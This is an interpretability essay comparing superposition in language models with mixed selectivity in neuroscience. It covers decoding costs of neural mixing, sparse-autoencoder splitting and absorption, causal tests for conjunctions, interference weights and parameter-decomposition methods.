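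Researchers also cannot settle the matter by directly comparing brain and network activity. Liu and colleagues prove that, under superposition, standard measures of similarity depend on how each system encodes its features as well as on which features it has. If two systems encode the same m features in d neurons each, using independent random directions, their expected similarity score is about d/(d + m). With 1,000 neurons and 10,000 features, that is 0.09 on a scale where identical encodings score 1. Two systems that share only some of their features can score higher than two that share all of them, if the second pair compresses its features more.

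### What mixing costs

Mixing can make the original variables harder to recover. Orhan and Ma (2014), in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, calculated how much harder for a pattern common in the visual cortex, where a neuron's response to two stimuli is a weighted average of its responses to each alone. The stimuli in their model are angles, such as directions of motion. One group of neurons gives the first stimulus a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w, and another group does the reverse. At w = 1 there is no mixing, and at w = 1/2 every neuron weights the two stimuli equally.

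This averaging has no interaction term, since each neuron adds its response to one stimulus to its response to another. Orhan and Ma call this linear mixing, but warn that the term meant something else in the monkey study. In their usage, the response to each stimulus can be a curved function of its angle.

Their simplest version has two neurons and ignores the curves:

r₁ = ws₁ + (1 − w)s₂ + noise

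r₂ = (1 − w)s₁ + ws₂ + noise

The sum r₁ + r₂ gives s₁ + s₂ directly. The difference r₁ − r₂ gives only (2w − 1)(s₁ − s₂), so a decoder has to divide it by 2w − 1, which magnifies the noise. If each neuron has independent noise of variance σ², the estimate of s₁ has variance

(σ²/2) × [1 + 1/(2w − 1)²]

This is σ² without mixing, 1.9σ² at w = 0.8 and 13σ² at w = 0.6. At w = 1/2 the two neurons carry the same signal, and no decoder can separate the stimuli.

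In the full model, mixing reduced accuracy by several orders of magnitude for some pairs of stimuli, and the loss was greatest for similar stimuli. Going from no mixing to equal weights always reduced accuracy more than halving the response strength or doubling the noise variance did. The loss also grew with the number of stimuli. For up to six identical stimuli, the variance of the estimates grew roughly as the number of stimuli to the power of 0.82 or 2.2, depending on how the researchers chose the weights.

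Nonlinear mixing can be just as harmful. To a first approximation, the harm depends on how much the population's response to a change in one stimulus overlaps with its response to a change in the other. Orhan and Ma show that mixing does no harm if these two responses are perpendicular and the neurons' noise is independent. This is possible with negative weights, for example if one neuron responds to s₁ + s₂ and another to s₁ − s₂. Random mixing also performed very well in large populations.

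This explains why superposition can be much less harmful than averaging is in the visual cortex. In the two-neuron model, the directions for the two stimuli are (w, 1 − w) and (1 − w, w), which have a cosine similarity of 0.92 at w = 0.6. Random feature directions in a thousand dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03. The harm also depends on what later neurons compute. Orhan and Ma note that mixing is not necessarily harmful if the goal is to compute some function of the stimuli rather than to recover each one. A later layer that uses only a conjunction does not have to recover the two original features.

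Johnston (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, found that populations with nonlinear mixed selectivity make many fewer decoding errors than unmixed populations with the same number of spikes. For example, suppose a stimulus has three properties, each with ten possible values. An unmixed code needs 30 neurons, one for each value, and three are active at a time. A fully conjunctive code needs 1,000 neurons, one for each combination, and only one is active at a time. If one property changes, the unmixed code replaces one of its three active neurons, while the conjunctive code replaces its only active neuron. If both codes have the same total squared response, the squared distance between the old and new patterns is three times as large in the conjunctive code, so noise is less likely to make one look like the other.

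The two results do not conflict, because averaging brings the patterns for different stimuli closer together, while conjunctive neurons move them apart. But the conjunctive code in this example gains its reliability by using 33 times as many neurons, which is the opposite of superposition. Johnston also predicts that the brain will mix variables widely, even when no task requires it. Such mixing would be a biological counterpart to the apparently useless XORs in LLaMA-2-13B.

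### Separating conditions and generalizing across them

Nonlinear mixing that moves similar inputs apart also tends to move apart noisy versions of the same input. Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) observe in *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off* that a brain has to respond differently to similar inputs when the difference matters, but consistently when the difference is only noise. As the title indicates, the balance depends on the neurons' sparseness, or how rarely they respond. A neuron that responds only to a very specific combination distinguishes it well from similar ones, but may stop responding when noise changes the input slightly.

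The same tension affects generalization across contexts. If a code is additive, a readout for a that works when b is off also works when b is on, because a changes the activity in the same way in both cases. If each neuron responds to only one of the four combinations of a and b, a affects entirely different neurons depending on whether b is on, so the readout does not transfer at all.

A code can combine the two. Suppose a and b have perpendicular directions of length 1, and four other neurons each respond with strength γ in one of the four conditions. The table shows how similar a's direction with b off is to its direction with b on, and the size of the gap a linear classifier can use to separate a or the XOR.

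| Strength γ of the conjunctive neurons | Cosine similarity of a's two directions | Gap for a | Gap for a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.89 | 1.03 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.41 | 1 |

With γ = 1/4, a readout for *a* transfers well between contexts, and all 16 divisions are readable. But the gap for XOR is only about a quarter of the gap for *a*, so XOR is more sensitive to noise.

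Recordings from monkeys suggest that the brain uses a compromise of this kind. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) studied a task with several variables, some of them hidden from the monkey. They call a variable abstract if a decoder trained to read it in some conditions also works in others. In the hippocampus, the prefrontal cortex and simulated neural networks, several variables were abstract at once, but a linear classifier could also separate the conditions in many other ways. They also found that this geometry changed with events in the task and with the animals' performance.

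A high-dimensional code can therefore still be mostly additive. The probing results in language models are consistent with this, since Marks's truth probe transferred from "Alice:" to "Bob:" even though other probes could read XORs that involved the name. Linear mixing is also useful in a way that is easy to overlook when the focus is on dimensionality, because additive responses allow a readout to transfer.

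*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes a way to see the balance between separation and generalization in individual neurons. It plots each neuron on three axes, which measure its response to colour, to shape and to their interaction, which corresponds to XOR. If neurons mix the variables at random, they should spread out in all three directions, giving good separation but poor generalization. If their selectivity is minimal and structured, they should lie along fewer directions, giving poor separation but good generalization. Researchers could make the same plot for the neurons in a language model, using any two features that occur in all four combinations.

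### One phenomenon or two?

Superposed conjunctions can reasonably be regarded as a sparse form of nonlinear mixed selectivity. A universal-AND neuron meets the neuroscientists' definition exactly. In both fields, random nonlinear mixing followed by a linear readout is enough to make new combinations available, and a group of neurons can resolve what is ambiguous from any one of them. The three Pythia neurons identify "social security" only together, much as prefrontal neurons reveal the type of task only as a population.

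The case against equating superposition with mixed selectivity is that they solve different problems and can occur separately. For example, a layer with one neuron for every condition has the highest possible dimensionality and strong interactions, but no superposition. A linear superposed code has more features than neurons, but no interactions. The remedies also differ, since a population with too few dimensions needs more varied nonlinear responses, while a layer with too much interference needs more neurons or fewer active features.

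Mixed selectivity describes how one neuron responds, whereas superposition describes how many features a whole layer carries. Both can be true of the same network, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The monkey recordings show interactions but not a shortage of neurons, and much of the evidence for superposition is about storing features, which requires no interactions.

To show that a layer computes in superposition, researchers would have to estimate the interaction terms for many pairs of features, using inputs with both features, either one alone, or neither, and varying which other features are active. They would then have to fit a readout for the value of each AND, test it on new inputs, and count how many readouts work. That count would have to exceed the number of neurons in the layer. In a language model, this means thousands of conjunctions, far more than the 21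 word pairs that Gurnee and colleagues examined.

This is much harder in a brain. The number of independent components in the activity is always less than the number of conditions, so an experiment with 237 neurons would need at least 239 conditions before the components could outnumber the neurons. Eight binary variables would provide 256 conditions. Even then, the recorded neurons would be a tiny sample of the region, so having more components than recorded neurons would not show that the region had more features than neurons. In a language model, researchers can record every neuron in a layer, so the main obstacle is finding enough conjunctions to test.

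## What readable conjunctions mean for circuit analysis

Circuit analysis explains a model's behaviour by tracing which internal features cause which others, from the input to the output. For a conjunction such as "social security", a full account would identify the features that the model combines, the neurons that combine them and the predictions that depend on the result. A probe or a learned feature gives at most part of that account. The rest is hard to work out when conjunctions share neurons, because no neuron or weight belongs to only one of them.

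### Readable is not the same as used

A wide enough random layer makes the AND of every pair of features readable, so a successful probe doesn't show that later layers use the conjunction it finds. Shi and colleagues call this the gap between existence and use, and argue that closing it requires evidence about what happens downstream.

A high share of explained variance doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder has captured the model's computations either, because the autoencoder learns whatever helps it reconstruct the activations, whether or not the model uses it. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether their features capture the computations in Claude 3 Sonnet. Common evaluations can also be easy to score well on. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully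 trained ones on several of them.

Editing the activations gives better evidence, but the edit has to isolate the conjunction. Suppose a researcher removes everything a probe for "social security" responds to, and the model stops predicting "benefits". The edit may also have removed the separate features for "social" and "security", since a probe can detect their AND from those two features. In that case, the result wouldn't show whether the model uses the conjunction itself.

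### A causal test for one conjunction

The interaction term can be used to remove a conjunction while leaving its parts in place. The test needs texts with neither word ("border policy"), only one ("social policy" and "border security") and both ("social security"). A layer's interaction vector, I, is the interaction term of its average activations on these four kinds of text.

Subtracting I from the activations in the "both" cell moves their average to the fourth corner of the parallelogram, where it would be if the layer only added the two words. The rest of the model then runs as usual.

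The output has an interaction term too. Suppose the model's score for "benefits" as the next word is 1, 2, 2 and 7 in the four cells, in the order above. The output's interaction is then 7 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 4. If subtracting I lowers the score for "social security" from 7 to 4, the output's interaction falls from 4 to 1. Three of the four units therefore depend on the interaction in this layer, and later layers produce the remaining unit from the separate words.

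The opposite test is a transplant, which adds I to the activations for "social policy". This should raise the score for "benefits" if later layers use I as a signal for the whole phrase. If removing I lowers the score but transplanting it does not raise it, later layers may depend on both words being present in addition to I.

Any large enough edit can disrupt a model, so the effects need a baseline. Interaction vectors from other phrases, such as "blood pressure", make a stricter control than random directions of the same length, because later layers may respond less to random directions than to the directions of real features. The edit should also leave unrelated predictions unchanged.

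The estimated interaction vector I can be mostly noise, because it combines four averages that each have sampling error. With n independent texts per cell and similar variation in each cell, the error in I is about 2/√n times the typical distance between one text's activations and its cell's average, or about 6% of that distance for 1,000 texts. The interactions that make XORs readable in LLaMA-2-13B appear to be small, so an error of this size could matter. If I is mostly noise, estimates calculated separately from two halves of the texts will usually not point in the same direction.

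If the test succeeds, the layer carries a conjunction that the model uses for this output on texts like these. The test does not show that this layer computed the conjunction, since an earlier layer may have done so. It also does not show that the layer's neurons serve other conjunctions.

Failure can mean different things:

- The output has no interaction in the first place. The model does not act on the conjunction here, even if a probe can read it.
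- The output has an interaction, but removing I does not change it. The model uses the conjunction but gets it from elsewhere, for example by computing it again in a later layer or by reading it from another position in the text.
- Removing I has an effect, but the controls have an equally large one. The edit has probably just damaged the model.

Measuring the interaction again in the layers after the edit would help with the second case, since a conjunction that a later layer recomputes should reappear there.

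### What an autoencoder does with red squares

A researcher who isn't looking for a particular conjunction usually starts from a learned dictionary. But sparse autoencoders can learn features for conjunctions that the model never computed and miss ones that it did, as a small example shows.

Suppose every input is red or blue, and a circle or a square. The directions for these four properties are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, and the model represents each input by adding the two that apply. An autoencoder has a set of units, or latents, each with a direction of length 1, and its penalty is the sum of their activations. All the dictionaries below reconstruct every input exactly.

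| Latents in the dictionary | Latents active on a red square | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| red, blue, circle, square | red, square | 2.00 |
| the same four, plus red square | red square | 1.85 |
| red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle | red square | 1.41 |

The first dictionary matches the model, but it has the highest penalty. A red square lies √2 from the origin, so a single latent pointing straight at it needs an activation of about 1.41, while two perpendicular latents need 1 each, for a total of 2. By the triangle inequality, no dictionary can represent the red square with a total activation below √2.

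In the last row, the autoencoder has split "red" into red squares and red circles, which is called feature splitting. The model contains no conjunction, but the autoencoder computes one with its own ReLU, as √2 × ReLU(red + square − 1). With two colours and two shapes, this dictionary is no larger than the first. Ten colours and ten shapes would need 100 latents instead of 20, so a limited dictionary would probably have latents only for the most common combinations. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary generally has to be to include a feature for it. Combinations are rarer than their parts, so more of them should appear as dictionaries grow.

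The middle row illustrates absorption. Once a latent for red squares exists, the penalty is lower if the "red" and "square" latents are inactive whenever the red-square latent is active. The "red" latent can stay inactive on red squares by computing ReLU(red − square). It then responds to red circles but not to red squares, although the model represents "red" in the same way for both. The latent's interaction term is −1, while the model's is zero. A researcher who traced a circuit from this latent would conclude that the model doesn't detect the colour of red squares.

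Now suppose the model does compute the conjunction, and red squares add a further perpendicular vector of length 1/2. If all four combinations are equally common, a dictionary of the four separate properties can still explain 98.5% of the variance. Its reconstruction adds a colour and a shape, so the reconstruction's interaction term is zero. The model's entire interaction is in the reconstruction error, which is 1.5% of the variance and easy to dismiss as noise.

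Running all four combinations through both the model and the dictionary solves this problem. The model's interaction vector is exactly the sum of the interactions in the reconstruction and in the error. In the first half of the example, the comparison would show that the latents have an interaction but the model does not. In the second half, it would show that the dictionary has lost an interaction that the model has.

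Transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, are better suited to conjunctions. If "red" and "square" are simply added in the input but interact in the output, the layer must have produced the interaction, and a latent for red squares may describe that step correctly. But transcoders have their own ReLUs and usually a similar penalty, so they can also introduce a combination latent when the layer's output is additive.

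### Circuits without private neurons

Even a conjunction that passes the causal test may have no dedicated neurons. In the universal-AND layer with 10,000 neurons and 1,000 features, each neuron helps compute the conjunctions of about 1,250 pairs of features, and each pair relies on about 25 neurons. Setting one neuron to zero weakens the signal for each of its pairs by about 4%, which makes all 1,250 conjunctions slightly less accurate but has no clear effect on any one of them. A researcher who ablates one neuron at a time could easily conclude that none of the neurons matters.

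Ablating all 25 neurons for one pair works much better, even though each of those neurons is shared with other pairs. It removes that conjunction completely, while other pairs that include one of the same two features lose about 5% of their neurons on average, and pairs with neither feature lose 0.25%.

This depends on the sparse construction. In the network that Newgas trained on the same task, every readout used every neuron, so there was no smaller group of neurons to ablate. Removing a conjunction from such a network requires editing a direction in its activations, as in the causal test.

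### Weights that connect unrelated features

Reading a circuit from the weights is a more ambitious goal than explaining one output, because the circuit would describe the model on every input. Individual neurons are hard to interpret, so researchers calculate *virtual weights* instead. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one feature on another, found by multiplying the matrices between them.

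Overlap between features affects the virtual weights. When the next layer reads the 120° code along its three feature directions, the virtual weight from each feature is 1 to its own output and −1/2 to each of the other two. The negative weights serve no purpose and come only from the overlap.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call them interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* and give two definitions. The first defines interference as the difference between the observed weight and the weight that an ideal, uncompressed network would have. The second counts a weight as interference if setting it to zero does not increase the loss. In one of their small networks, 100 features shared 20 dimensions. When they trained it twice from different starting values, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights were unrelated between the two runs.

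Removing the small weights is not enough to eliminate interference, because useful and interfering weights can overlap in size. Olah and colleagues found this overlap when they trained a network with 128 features in 16 dimensions to imitate a sparse set of connections. They describe the work as preliminary and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence, but a later study has replicated the basic behaviour. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trained a method to rank the virtual weights in a similar network. Keeping only the highest-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping them all, so some of the others increased the loss.

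The best evidence from a language model comes from Turner, Wu and Batson's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). They took a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, replaced its neurons with a transcoder, and expanded the model into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs.

In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. Other paths usually outweigh it. Here, the path through attention favours "ely" and the path through the neurons favours "ATION", but "E" is the only continuation to which every path gives a fairly high score.

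A large weight can therefore have almost no effect. To find the weights that matter, Turner and colleagues estimated how much each one changes the model's output probabilities (its *effectiveness*) and whether removing it raises or lowers the loss (its *helpfulness*). The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". The most effective weights overall were overwhelmingly helpful, but those of middling effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful.

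Another example from the same paper shows how weights can suggest the wrong circuit even when they have real effects. One learned feature responds to line breaks in lists of declarations in code. It depends on attention to detect the surrounding code, while negative weights from spaces and similar tokens stop it from responding to them. Its largest positive weights, however, come from positions in the text, which suggests that it detects where a token is. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. The feature resembles a conjunction of "line break" and "list of declarations", but the line-break token has only a weak positive weight, so a search for two large positive weights would miss it.

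Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, which lowers the probability of the correct token by roughly 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues conclude that a better ranking would not make the description much shorter, and that progress depends on finding better units than tokens and transcoder features.

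Interference weights can also matter on unusual inputs. An attacker can activate many overlapping features whose interference adds up in the same direction. Shi and colleagues report that one toy model's vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed. A circuit that leaves out these weights may describe ordinary behaviour well but miss what happens under attack. Olah and colleagues think analysis for AI alignment can probably ignore interference weights, but say this claim needs serious scrutiny.

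### Three ways to analyse shared computation

Attribution graphs, which researchers used to trace addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, avoid the problem by explaining one prompt at a time. Each graph includes only the transcoder latents that are active on its prompt, so it omits large weights between features that never occur together. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying such graphs. Of the three approaches, this one has worked on the largest models. Its most convincing result for conjunctions is still the swapped entry in Haiku's addition table.

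The graph's weakness is that it describes a substitute for the model. Its latents are subject to splitting and absorption, and whatever the transcoder misses remains in an error term. A graph for one prompt also doesn't show what the same latents do on other prompts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds that a transcoder computes differently from the original layer, so it is hard to work out which parameters to edit to change a behaviour.

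One method decomposes the parameters themselves, writing each weight matrix as a sum of simple components that each read one direction and write another. A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, so several components can share a neuron. A second network predicts which components are necessary for each input. Training removes the others, fully or partly, in the combinations most likely to change the output, and penalizes any resulting change.

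This should discourage splitting. Suppose that a table of weights turns the direction for "red" into a vector v. If the method split this step into one component for red squares and another for red circles, each would have to produce v on its own. But both would read the same "red" direction, so if the input were a red square, leaving the supposedly unnecessary red-circle component in place would produce 2v. Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They report less feature splitting than with transcoders and a better tradeoff between the number of active parts and the accuracy of the reconstruction. Editing the components behind the model's emoticon predictions also changed those predictions as expected.

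The method would describe a universal-AND layer differently than a transcoder would. The input weights naturally split into 1,000 components, one per feature, each connecting its feature to its own set of neurons. The pairs would appear only in the next weight matrix, as components that read from one group of neurons and write the result. The AND happens between the two matrices, when two input components together push the same neurons above their threshold. Explaining the layer therefore requires describing how the components interact at the neurons, as well as listing them.

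A deeper objection is that a network's weights may not be a sum of separate mechanisms, as the method assumes. Olah and colleagues give an example in which two features point in opposite directions along one dimension, and the network has to double each. A single weight of 2 doubles both. Two separate mechanisms would each need a weight of 2, but those add up to 4. One could call the shared weight a single mechanism, but Olah and colleagues expect this to seem less natural when features share their weights only partly. The method also depends on test cases with known answers, and these can be misleading, as Bhagat and colleagues found with the compressed-computation network.

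The remaining approach is to train a model whose computations overlap less. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) does this by forcing most of the model's weights to be zero during training. For a set of simple tasks, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Among models with the same number of nonzero weights, larger ones were more capable and easier to interpret.

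The universal AND suggests why extra neurons might help. If the next layer reads all 499,500 pairs, the shared layer needs only 10,000 neurons but about 13 million nonzero weights, because each readout uses 25 neurons. Giving every pair its own neuron takes 50 times as many neurons but only about 1.5 million nonzero weights. Sharing therefore saves neurons but uses more weights, which makes it less useful for a model with plenty of neurons and a limited number of weights.

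The main weakness is that the sparse model is not the one people use. The study also trains linear maps, called bridges, between a sparse model and an existing dense one, so that findings about the first might carry over to the second. Sparser weights also reduce a model's capability at a given size. Turner and colleagues cite a replication which found that small circuits can be unfaithful to what the model computes.

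The causal test is still necessary with all of these methods. Whether a conjunction appears as a latent, a component after the ReLU or a single neuron, removing the interaction should have the predicted effect on the original model's output.

### If the computation is not boolean or sparse

Most of the theory assumes that features are either on or off, that few are on at once, and that interference between them is small and random. Real models may meet none of these conditions.

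Related features often occur together, and then interference can be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features are strongly correlated, a network can arrange their directions so that interference adds to the correct signal. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features overlap because they are related. In its example, three features from a hand game overlap with one another, as do two features from a coin. An ordinary dictionary would return five separate directions and lose the grouping.

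Even the random universal-AND layer has some structure of this kind. Two conjunctions with a common feature, such as "red square" and "red circle", share about 20 times as many neurons as two unrelated conjunctions. Treating all overlap as noise would discard this evidence of the common feature.

The objection to boolean features has good experimental support. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months in circles. They call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation divides it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. By this definition, an additive code for independent colours and shapes is reducible, but a circle is not. Intervention experiments indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to solve problems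 such as which day comes two days after Saturday.

Sparse autoencoders tend to hide such circular features. Locating a point on a circle takes two numbers, but the sparsity penalty discourages two latents from being active together. Engels and colleagues argue that the dictionary instead learns many latents that point to different parts of the circle. They recovered the circles by grouping latents with similar directions. Someone who examined the latents separately might find ones for "Monday" and "Tuesday" and mistake each for a boolean feature.

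This changes what a conjunction looks like. If the model treated days as boolean features, adding any of seven offsets to any of seven days would take a table of 49 conjunctions. With a circle, the day is an angle α and the offset is an angle β, and the answer has coordinates

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Four products replace the 49 entries. These products are also interactions, so the four cells given by two days and two offsets still have an interaction term that is generally not zero. The causal test therefore works for continuous features as well, but it can't by itself distinguish a lookup table from a rotation. That requires testing intermediate values. Between Monday and Tuesday, a table should switch from one entry to another, while a rotation should change the answer smoothly. Engels and colleagues report that the circular features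 respect a continuous notion of time, which favours the rotation.

The choice of description also affects whether there is any superposition. Seven boolean features for the days of the week would be in superposition in a two-dimensional plane because they outnumber its dimensions, but a single circular feature would not. Similarly, a layer that seems to compute 49 conjunctions with a few neurons may be computing only the two coordinates of an angle. Finding more readable conjunctions than neurons is therefore convincing evidence of computation in superposition only if the conjunctions don't reduce to a simpler computation.
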